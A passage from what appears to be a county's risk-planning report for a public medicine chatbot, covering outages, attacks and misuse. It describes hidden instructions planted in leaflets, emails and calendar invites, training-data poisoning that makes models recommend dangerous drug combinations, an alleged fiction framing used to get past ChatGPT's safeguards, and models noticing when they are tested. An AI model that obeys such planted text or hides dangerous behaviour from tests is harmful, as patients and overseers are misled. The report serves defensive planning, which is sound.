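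The county's rule for urgent messages helps only if ordinary software on the page applies it before the message goes to the model. Otherwise the urgent flag is stuck in the same queue as the model's answer. The page always shows the emergency number, but someone watching the typing indicator may not notice it.

The page also needs a timer. If no word of the reply has appeared after ten seconds, a message replaces the dots: "The chatbot isn't working. If someone has swelling of the face, trouble breathing, heavy bleeding or has collapsed, call 911 now." The poison control number follows for everything else. The timer has to run in the resident's browser, because one on the chatbot's server could freeze along with the chatbot. After three timeouts in five minutes, the software sends every new visitor straight to the static page, so that they don't each have to wait ten seconds first.

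The ten-second limit is a guess until the county measures how quickly replies normally start. If the limit is too short, the message will appear on ordinary evenings and residents will learn to ignore it, but if it is too long, the husband will keep waiting.

The county files the case under outage: "The supplier's model slows down after the nurse line has closed (cause), so a man keeps watching a frozen screen instead of calling 911 (hazard), and his wife, who is having a severe allergic reaction (person harmed), dies or suffers brain damage (harm)."

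## Planning for attacks on the system

An attacker can freeze the chatbot by flooding it with automated requests, which has the same effect as an accidental server overload. The attacker can also do this at ten at night, when the nurse line is closed, and repeat it the next evening. Planners therefore have to assume that someone will attack the weakest part of the system at the worst time.

An attack can hurt people even if the attacker doesn't intend it to. A supplement seller may want the chatbot to recommend a product, and a vandal may only want it to talk nonsense. Other attackers already work inside the organisation. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and treats staff with routine access to data as the main threat, because they can alter records without breaking in.

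The county lists each opening with someone who could use it.

| Opening | Who could use it | What a resident might face |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone who plants text that the developer collects | A model that gives unsafe advice when a certain phrase appears |
| Document store | Someone who breaks into a publisher's website | A reply that plays down a warning |
| Incoming messages | The maker of a harmful browser extension | A question that changes before the chatbot receives it |
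| Phone transfer | Someone with access to the phone company's settings | A stranger on the line instead of a nurse |
| Staff accounts | A former contractor whose password still works | A chatbot whose standing instructions no longer mention emergencies |
| Volume of requests | Anyone with enough automated traffic | A page that stops responding |

The county's chatbot reads only approved leaflets and residents' messages. An assistant that also reads email or searches the web is far more exposed to attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker only has to place text where the system will find it, and doesn't need access to the user's conversation.

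### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

The model receives the county's standing instructions, the daughter's question and the leaflet passages as one stream of tokens. The software can add a label such as "reference material starts here", but the label is only more tokens and can't guarantee that the model will treat the text after it as information rather than instructions.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into an ordinary form and the database ran it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no such separation and that prompt injection may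 never be fully fixed. The article compares a model to a deputy with real powers, whom an outsider can talk into using them. It advises organisations to reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it could do, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### From an altered leaflet to a harmful answer

Suppose an intruder gets into the website of a publisher that the pharmacist approved last year. The intruder adds a few sentences to the ibuprofen leaflet describing its interaction warnings as out of date, and puts them in a part of the file that browsers don't display, so anyone who opens the leaflet sees the usual page.

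The weekly job copies the file into the store as approved material. Two days later the daughter asks whether her father can take ibuprofen with warfarin, and the search returns the altered passage because it is about the right drug. The model follows the hidden text and replies that a low dose is now considered safe, with a link to a well-known publisher.

Some of the safeguards against faults don't help here. The leaflet hasn't expired, so checking its date would not catch the problem. A second model that compares the reply with the leaflet finds that they agree, and the hidden text could mislead that model too. The database check does stop this reply, but it would not stop one that told people to take a double dose after missing one, because that advice involves only one drug.

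The pharmacist might catch the problem by reading transcripts, but probably not at once. If the altered leaflet affects ten conversations a week and the pharmacist reads a random 200 of about 3,850 weekly transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one affected transcript is about 41% in the first week. The chance rises to 88% after four weeks, by which time about 40 residents have received the false advice.

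### Laboratory attacks that could injure someone

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of them, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message. The models gave unsafe or unsuitable advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94%) and in 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. One scenario resembled the county's case. It involved a painkiller that interacts dangerously with an antidepressant, and the attack worked all nine times. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model was still giving the bad advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

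The researchers then tried to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. These models are now more than a year old, and the hidden text was in the patient's own message. A model may respond differently to text in a leaflet, so the county can't use 94% as the success rate for its document store.

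Data poisoning corrupts a model earlier, by planting harmful examples in the material it learns from. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave models extra training on answers that recommended dangerous drug combinations, then tested them on real patients' notes. After this training, GPT-4 recommended such combinations for 77% of the notes, compared with 1% when the training used clean answers. Ordinary exams would barely have revealed the change. A poisoned GPT-4o scored 80.2% on one set of medical questions, compared with 80.8% for the clean version, although it lost 6.5 points on another.

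Yang and colleagues controlled the whole set of extra training examples, which few outsiders could do. Other researchers have tested how little poisoned data an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 planted documents compromised models of very different sizes, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this attack only made the models produce gibberish, and that the largest was much smaller than today's leading models.

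The amount of clean data can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to teach small models a harmless hidden habit, answering "Michael" in German. One model learned it from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, it showed the habit at most 4% of the time. A supplier therefore can't show that a model is safe just by showing that bad examples made up a tiny share of its training data.

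Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cite earlier research in which medical misinformation in only 0.001% of a model's training text made the model more likely to write harmful medical advice. This is the most worrying result for the county. They also cite evidence that hidden behaviours can survive later safety training. The county can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it can ask where the data came from and how the supplier tested for hidden behaviours. The county's database check and required warnings work the same way whether or not the model is poisoned.

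Even a sound model can injure someone if it receives false data. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, examined five AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. One recommends insulin doses from a patient's glucose readings, so a false reading could lead to a dangerous dose. The researchers searched public records on the software and connections that the devices rely on, and confirmed 36 security flaws that could let an attacker insert false data, 14 of which had no fix yet. They did not attack any device, so the count doesn't show how easily someone could hurt a patient. The devices predict or measure rather than generate text, but a chatbot that read glucose meters would have the same weakness.

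An attack on an assistant that operates household equipment can put people at risk in their homes. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts. They put instructions in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. When the user later asked an ordinary question about the day's events, the assistant could follow those instructions and open a window or switch on the boiler.

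Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, but that rating also counts lost money and privacy. They placed an open window one step below a threat to life on their safety scale, mainly because a burglar could climb in. Google responded by adding confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of hidden instructions. The researchers estimated that mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

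### Attacks seen in the field

Attackers outside the laboratory have mostly had other aims. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems. In the main web sample, roughly one page in 124,000 contained such an instruction. Site owners had written most of the instructions, often to confuse or identify bots or to protect their content. The most common type told the model to return random numbers. Because the search relied on known phrases, it would have missed subtler wording.

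The team also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models obeyed instructions in a page up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when it kept its structure. This matters for the county because its weekly job turns leaflets into plain text. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, so the job should delete those parts before it stores anything. It would still miss instructions in tiny or pale text.

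The gap between 8% and 94% probably has several causes. Laboratory attackers write for a particular model and a particular harm, while much of the attack text on the web is aimed at any bot that reads it. The models and test conditions also differed. Neither figure measures how likely the county's own chatbot is to be attacked.

Some companies use hidden prompts to influence an AI assistant's later answers. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 such prompts in links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies, in sectors including health, which hid them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button could add an instruction to the assistant's memory, such as to treat the company as a trusted source in future. The prompts were advertising, but a clinic selling an unproven treatment could use the same method to influence the assistant's answers to a patient's later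 questions about cancer.

More serious attempts may follow. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents. Reputable companies can also inject prompts. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that asked for data from users' computers, as part of its defences against abuse, and has said it will stop. A list of trusted publishers therefore does not guarantee that their pages are free of prompts aimed at agents.

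### Filters, training and firmer instructions

Many defences are meant to stop a model from following hidden instructions. A filter can scan incoming text, the developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, and the deployer can word its own instructions more firmly. *INFUSE* (2026) compared several of these defences in a test of 19 models and 41,824 attacks. Firmer instructions helped most, but their effect on the models' usefulness varied. Filters built to catch harmful chat messages worked poorly on instructions buried in other material. More capable models were not necessarily harder to hijack.

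An attacker who can keep trying has an advantage over all of these defences. If a filter stops 95% of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the filter has only a 0.6% chance of stopping 100 different attempts in a row. In practice attempts resemble one another, so the odds are less extreme, but Doshi and colleagues note that attackers may tailor their wording to a specific defence. The NCSC article warns especially about filters that look for known phrases, because anyone can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

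In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, but a refined attack worked four times out of five on the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Training on more attacks isn't a dependable defense either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which such training left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

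Filters and firm instructions are still worth having because they are cheap and should stop many of the crude malicious instructions found on the web, but the county shouldn't rely on them to prevent an injury.

### Limiting what the system can read, remember and do

NIST's AI 600-1 suggests testing a system against prompt injection and data poisoning. The NCSC article recommends designing the system so that ordinary software restricts what it can do, to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

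The principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the access it needs. The article applies this to models with the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. A leaflet's publisher isn't allowed to transfer calls, so once the model has read a leaflet, it should not be able to start a transfer by itself. The county's check for urgent messages already runs before the model reads anything, so a leaflet can't affect it. If the model later suggests a transfer, the page shows a button and the resident decides whether to go ahead.

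This also keeps untrusted text away from important decisions. The phone number behind the button is fixed in the software, and hidden text can't change it or remove the emergency number from the page.

Each limit costs residents or staff something.

| Limit | What an attacker could still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No tools except search and the nurse transfer | Give bad advice | Residents can't order prescriptions through the chatbot |
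| No memory between conversations | Affect any conversation that uses an altered leaflet | People who take ten medicines have to list them each time |
| Pharmacist approves changes to leaflets | Slip in a change that looks reasonable | Staff time, and slower updates |
| Required warnings added by ordinary software | Mislead people about drugs that aren't on the list | Longer replies, with some irrelevant warnings |
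| Two people approve changes to standing instructions | Succeed if both approvers are careless or working together | Urgent corrections take longer |

Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy and usefulness in return for firm guarantees, but they didn't measure how much users would lose. The county can estimate this by counting how often test users fail to get help with each limit switched on.

A system with more powerful tools needs a person to confirm dangerous actions. Goh and colleagues give the example of a hospital assistant that drafts changes to a patient's medicines but can't update the medication list until a clinician approves them. The approval screen should show the exact drug and dose from the pending order, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring summary of a dangerous change.

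For each leaflet in the document store, the county records where it came from, when it arrived and who approved it, and keeps every earlier edition. When a new edition arrives, software shows the pharmacist all the changed text, including anything a browser would hide. If 2% of the 1,800 documents change in a week, the pharmacist has 36 to review, which takes three hours at five minutes each.

The chatbot uses the old edition in the meantime, which is dangerous if the new one lowers a maximum dose. The pharmacist therefore reviews changes to doses and warnings on the day they arrive, and the software stops using withdrawn leaflets immediately. An intruder could abuse that rule by falsely marking leaflets as withdrawn, but the chatbot would then decline to answer instead of giving false reassurance, and a sudden run of withdrawals would alert staff.

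If someone finds an altered leaflet, the county can restore the last good edition and identify every conversation that used the altered one. It can't phone the residents who had those conversations, because the chatbot has no login. The best it can do is put a correction at the top of the page and warn local pharmacies and the hospital.

To limit flooding, Goh and colleagues recommend capping the number of requests from each internet address. Many people at a public library or shelter may share one address, so the county sets a higher cap for known shared addresses and sends anyone who exceeds it to the static page. If flooding still brings the chatbot down, staff follow the outage plan.

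### The entry for an altered leaflet

Singapore's government technology agency has a template for wording such entries, described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025). It traces each risk from a part of the system, through a way it can fail, to a hazard. One example is prompt injection through malicious websites. The template doesn't cover who gets hurt, so the county keeps its own four parts and adds the opening that the attacker used. Khoo and colleagues also suggest listing only risks that research or real cases support. The altered leaflet would qualify, but the county doesn't adopt this rule because an attacker may try something no one has tried before.

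The county classifies this case as an attack: "An intruder hides text in an approved publisher's leaflet, which the weekly job copies into the document store (cause). The chatbot then describes the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin as out of date (hazard). A resident's father who takes both drugs (person harmed) has a serious bleed (harm)."

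## Planning for people who use the system to hurt others

A man who wants to poison his wife can ask the county's chatbot about her medicines and get the same correct answer as anyone else. Limits on what the chatbot can access and store won't stop him, because his request looks ordinary.

Some forms of malicious use deserve more effort than others. For each form, the county asks what generative AI adds to what a person could already do, and whether the evidence comes from cases, experiments or forecasts.

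### What the system adds

Making a convincing sexual image of a real person used to take editing skill and time. An image generator needs only a photo and a sentence of instructions, so anyone can now make such an image of anyone whose picture is online. Real cases provide plenty of evidence of this.

AI's contribution to stalking is harder to judge. In March 2026, a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up and soon wrote about raping and murdering his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. A police officer who read the log saw signs of rehearsal and planning. But the log contained only the man's side of the conversation, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT contributed. He also harassed the woman from phone numbers generated by apps, which doesn't require AI.

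Swindlers have long written letters and impersonated grandsons on the phone. AI lets one person do this to thousands of people, fluently in many languages and with a cloned voice. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. The county's list leaves out harm that is only financial, but blackmail with a faked nude picture belongs on it because it can drive a teenager to suicide.

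Someone planning violence can already find a lot of information with a search engine, but a chatbot can also tailor its answers to that person's plan and may encourage it. The evidence comes from individual cases, most of them still in dispute. For example, Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over a 2025 university shooting in which the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

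Cyberattacks can injure people by shutting down a hospital or a water plant. Models can speed up writing malicious code and finding weaknesses to exploit. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of real attacks that used AI, some by groups linked to states. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses, which leave out any attacks the companies didn't notice.

The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests. A novice can already read published papers but may get stuck on practical steps that a model could help with. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help, so they released them with extra safeguards. This is far from proof that a novice could succeed, but an attack could kill so many people that the companies had good reason not to wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more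 often detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

Any of these requests could reach the county's chatbot, because it runs on a general-purpose model and has no login. The model's developer sees every message as coming from the county's account, so someone could use the page for requests that would get a personal account banned. If the developer suspended the county's account instead, every resident would lose the service. The county reduces this risk with a separate program that blocks messages unrelated to medicines or health before they reach the model.

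### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give it a photo of a real person and, with a short prompt, have it produce an image of that person undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that it generated images of children in sexualised positions, and that some showed them being physically hurt. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the people affected included women, celebrities and politicians, and that the images were made from ordinary photos they had posted online.

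Vergnolle reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's policy brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* gives a less exact estimate of the total, referring to millions of sexualised images of women and children.

X supplied the photos, the editing tool and the audience in one place. A user with a separate program would have had to save the photo, alter it and post it, and might have given up before finishing.

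The UK regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5, 2026 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK’s Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. X soon announced measures to stop users editing pictures into explicit images. On January 15 Ofcom welcomed them but kept the investigation open, as the law firm CMS recounts in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

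The measures did not solve the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such images on Grok.

In October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, and it had not yet decided whether X broke the law. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission is also investigating, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

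A woman whose picture spread in January needed help within hours, regardless of what regulators decided later. UK law already requires platforms to make illegal content easy to report and to remove it quickly once they know about it. The Safe Social Media Act, a Canadian bill from June 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026), would require social networks to block sexualised deepfakes. Chatbot services would have to accept complaints, but they would not be covered by the duty to block such images.

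A deployer whose system makes images needs a way for victims to report an image without opening an account, because they may never have used the system. A person should answer each report the same day. Staff can then store a digital fingerprint of the image, called a hash, so that software can block identical copies. Slightly altered copies may still get through, and nobody can delete what other people have already saved.

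It is safer not to let a chatbot handle pictures. The county's chatbot can't accept or produce them, so the register needs only a sentence explaining why this row is empty. The county still gives the hospital and police a named contact, so they can ask staff to preserve a conversation if they suspect someone used the chatbot to hurt another person.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the town's secondary school before killing herself. According to Bond, about two dozen other people were injured.

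Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account, and staff had reviewed it. According to one lawsuit, the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

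The attacker then opened a second account, so the ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police released her name.

The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September, following seven suits in April. Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that British Columbia also sued, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. Whether a call would have prevented it depends on what officers would have found and been allowed to do in the summer of 2025.

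It is also uncertain what ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A magazine article alleges that it described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to present her requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers further allegations from November. Another person may have been involved. In October, prosecutors charged a 30-year-old from Washington state with conspiracy, according to *'I shot them'* (Holliday, 2026).

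By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had dropped its rule that a user must mention a target, a method and a time before staff could call the police, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the June 2025 account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It would also answer more cautiously after warning signs in recent chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). History students will get less help as a result, which seems a minor drawback if the limits work, but OpenAI has not yet published evidence that they do.

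### Ninety-nine real threats in 10,100 alarms

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, and 100 of them contain a real threat. Its detector catches 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. Staff would get 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 102 would be real. Even a 0.1% error rate produces mostly false alarms when harmless conversations outnumber threats by 100,000 to one. This is called the base-rate problem.

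| Arrangement | Real threats found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| First detector, then human review | 89 | 100 | 47% |

The last row assumes that reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and recognise 90% of the real threats. If the company reported every remaining case, more than half of its reports would be about people who posed no threat, and it would still miss 11 of the 100 real threats.

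Reviewing 10,100 alarms at ten minutes each would also take one person about 42 weeks, and a real threat could sit in the queue for months. OpenAI seems to have had this problem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material.

In this example, strangers would also read private conversations from about 10,000 people who had threatened nobody. Some would be novelists, and others would be frightened of someone else. If users learn that staff may read their chats, a woman with a violent husband may decide not to ask for advice. Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that low reporting thresholds would encourage corporate surveillance and expose users to police investigations.

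A wrongful report to the police can also hurt someone. OpenAI reportedly gave this as a reason for caution, since officers who turn up unannounced could distress a young person. That account comes from *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, which represents the families suing the company.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. To judge whether the threshold for referral is right, an outsider would need to know how many conversations staff reviewed and how many referrals the police found justified. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which may include some of these figures.

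False alarms are easier for a small deployer to handle. At the same rates, the county's 200,000 conversations a year would include two real threats and produce about 200 false alarms, or four a week, which is few enough for staff to read each conversation carefully. But any one alarm is still about 99% likely to be false, so an alarm is only a reason to read the conversation.

### When to call the police

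The Florida case shows how a referral can work. OpenAI reported the man to the FBI, which passed his chats to the local sheriff in May 2026. Deputies checked on his former girlfriend and found that she had kept screenshots of his threats, which gave them evidence beyond his chats. They arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. Police can also check claims that staff can't verify by reading a chat. The man had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

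*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a less settled case, in which a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

Canada is still debating what the law should require. The government's summary of its June bill lists several duties for chatbot services, but calling the police is not among them. In *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, Lee, a lawyer, argues that the province could prevent the next failure to report sooner by passing a reporting law than by suing. Geist would first require companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make each year.

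A reporting law would still need a threshold. Lee has in mind a "credible, specific threat", but in June 2025 OpenAI decided that the attacker's account didn't show credible and imminent planning. A law that left this judgement to the company might not have changed its decision, while one that required a report for every violent conversation would flood the police with false alarms.

The county writes its own rule before launch and has its lawyer check it against privacy law:

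- A trained supervisor reads each flagged conversation within an hour, including at night.
- The supervisor calls the police if someone appears to intend serious harm to another person. The user doesn't have to state a method or a date.
- A second person must agree, unless waiting could cost a life.
- Staff send only the relevant conversation, record their reasons, and publish the number of reports each year.

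People at risk of harming themselves need a different response, so this rule does not cover them. The county has little to give the police, because the chatbot has no login. Staff may have only a time and an internet address, which could belong to a library.

### What the developer and the deployer can each do

OpenAI built its model and runs ChatGPT, so it controls most of the safeguards, while the county rents its model and controls only some.

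| Mitigation | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Developer | Harmful questions can look ordinary |
| Classifiers, programs that score messages for danger | Mainly the developer | False alarms, and threats in unusual wording |
| Monitoring and banning accounts | Developer | The person can open another account |
| Removing functions the service doesn't need | Deployer | Honest users lose them too |
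| Identity checks | Deployer | Some people have no documents, or won't ask about an embarrassing illness under their own name |
| Rate limits | Deployer | They slow down mass fraud, but a poisoner may need only one answer |
| A route for victims | Deployer | It helps only after the harm has begun |
| A rule for calling the police | Both | Wrongful reports and missed threats |

The county decides against identity checks, because they would drive away people with private questions and do little to stop a poisoner who asks an ordinary question. It also asks its supplier whether anyone monitors messages that arrive through a customer's account, and who would call the police about them. Without a written answer, each company could assume the other is handling this.

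Developers have much less control over misuse when anyone can download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can't see what people ask a copy on their own computers, and it can't ban them or recall the file. Users can run the copy without the classifier that the developer runs beside its hosted model. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and then share the altered version.

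A deployer that runs a downloaded model has to supply these safeguards itself. No supplier can withdraw the model, which makes outages less likely. But the deployer controls only its own service, and a determined poisoner can use another copy of the model. Other defences matter more against harms done with such copies, such as platforms that take images down and pharmacists who question an odd request.

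### A question about poisoning someone

Suppose a man types, "wifes on warfarin, what can i put in her tea that a doctor wouldnt spot". He has made it clear that he wants to poison his wife, so the chatbot refuses. It also shows the emergency and poison control numbers, in case he has already given her something. The software flags the message for the supervisor on duty, who reads it and applies the rule on when to contact the police.

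A man who wants to hurt his wife could ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her warfarin, just as an honest husband would. No detector could tell from the question alone which man is asking. The county still answers it because honest residents need the warning.

The county can leave out details that would mainly help a poisoner. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which ChatGPT may discuss violence for educational reasons but omits operational instructions. An honest husband needs to know that the combination is dangerous, which symptoms to look for and whom to call. He doesn't need to know what amount would kill his wife or whether a doctor would detect it, so the chatbot withholds that information whatever reason the user gives. A mother whose toddler has swallowed tablets may ask how many are fatal, but she should call poison control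 at once because fewer can still make a child seriously ill.

A poisoner can still learn from the warning that the two drugs are dangerous together, and the county records this in the register as a residual risk.

The county files the entry under malicious use: "A resident who wants to hurt his wife asks how to poison her (cause), so the chatbot tells him what to use and how to hide it (hazard), and his wife, who has never used the chatbot (person harmed), dies or is seriously injured (harm)."

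## Planning for inappropriate use without ill intent

A woman who asks the county's chatbot what to do when her father feels faint does not know that she is misusing it, unlike a man who asks it how to poison his wife. She asks because it answered her question about ibuprofen well. The county wrote down that the chatbot is not for emergencies, but in a project document she will never see.

### Misuse that a maker should expect

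Product safety engineers call inappropriate use without ill intent "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which advises safety standards committees on handling risk, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, people open paint tins with screwdrivers, so a screwdriver maker has to consider what happens when the shaft snaps. The guide includes children and older people among the users whose behaviour a supplier has to predict.

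The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines foreseeable misuse similarly, but also includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems. For example, a resident's own AI assistant might ask the county's chatbot her question and leave out the warning when it summarises the reply. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, must assess foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The Act doesn't bind an American county, but the county can assess its chatbot in the same way.

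Under both texts, the maker first changes the design, then adds safeguards against the remaining danger, and only then relies on information and warnings. A warning works only if people read it, remember it when it matters, and have an alternative. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a UK government guide, compares disclaimers on AI tools to "may contain nuts" labels, which people with allergies sometimes miss, with fatal results.

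A line in the terms of use forbidding emergency use may affect who pays after an injury, but it won't stop a frightened person from asking the system for help. It could even count against the county, as evidence that the county expected such use.

The county sorts the foreseeable uses into six kinds.

| Use | Example with the county's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Advice outside its scope | A man asks for a schedule for coming off his epilepsy medicine |
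| Reliance in an emergency | A daughter asks about painkillers while her father bleeds |
| Use by children | A 12-year-old looking after her brother asks how much cough syrup to give him |
| Mental health crisis | A resident asks how many tablets would be fatal |
| Emotional dependence | A widower chats every night about his late wife's medicines, and stops phoning his friends |
| A skipped professional check | A nurse reads the chatbot's reply to a caller without opening the leaflet |

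### Advice outside the system's scope

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. He had bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital.

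The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. It said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have mistaken an answer about chemistry for advice about food. A single case can't show whether he would have eaten normally without ChatGPT, or how often such cases occur.

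A recent lawsuit, whose claims no court has tested, is closer to the county's situation. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the parents of Bowen Wan, 31, allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan to reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used an older version that is no longer available.

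The drug's label calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so software that checked only the speed of the alleged plan would have approved it. The danger was in stopping seizure medication without a doctor's knowledge. The county's description already excludes changes to a prescribed dose. To enforce that, ordinary software has to recognise questions about stopping or reducing a medicine. The chatbot then explains that stopping can be dangerous and refers the resident to the prescriber, and it never writes a schedule for reducing the dose.

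### Good models and poor decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a knowledgeable model helps people make better decisions. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

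| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
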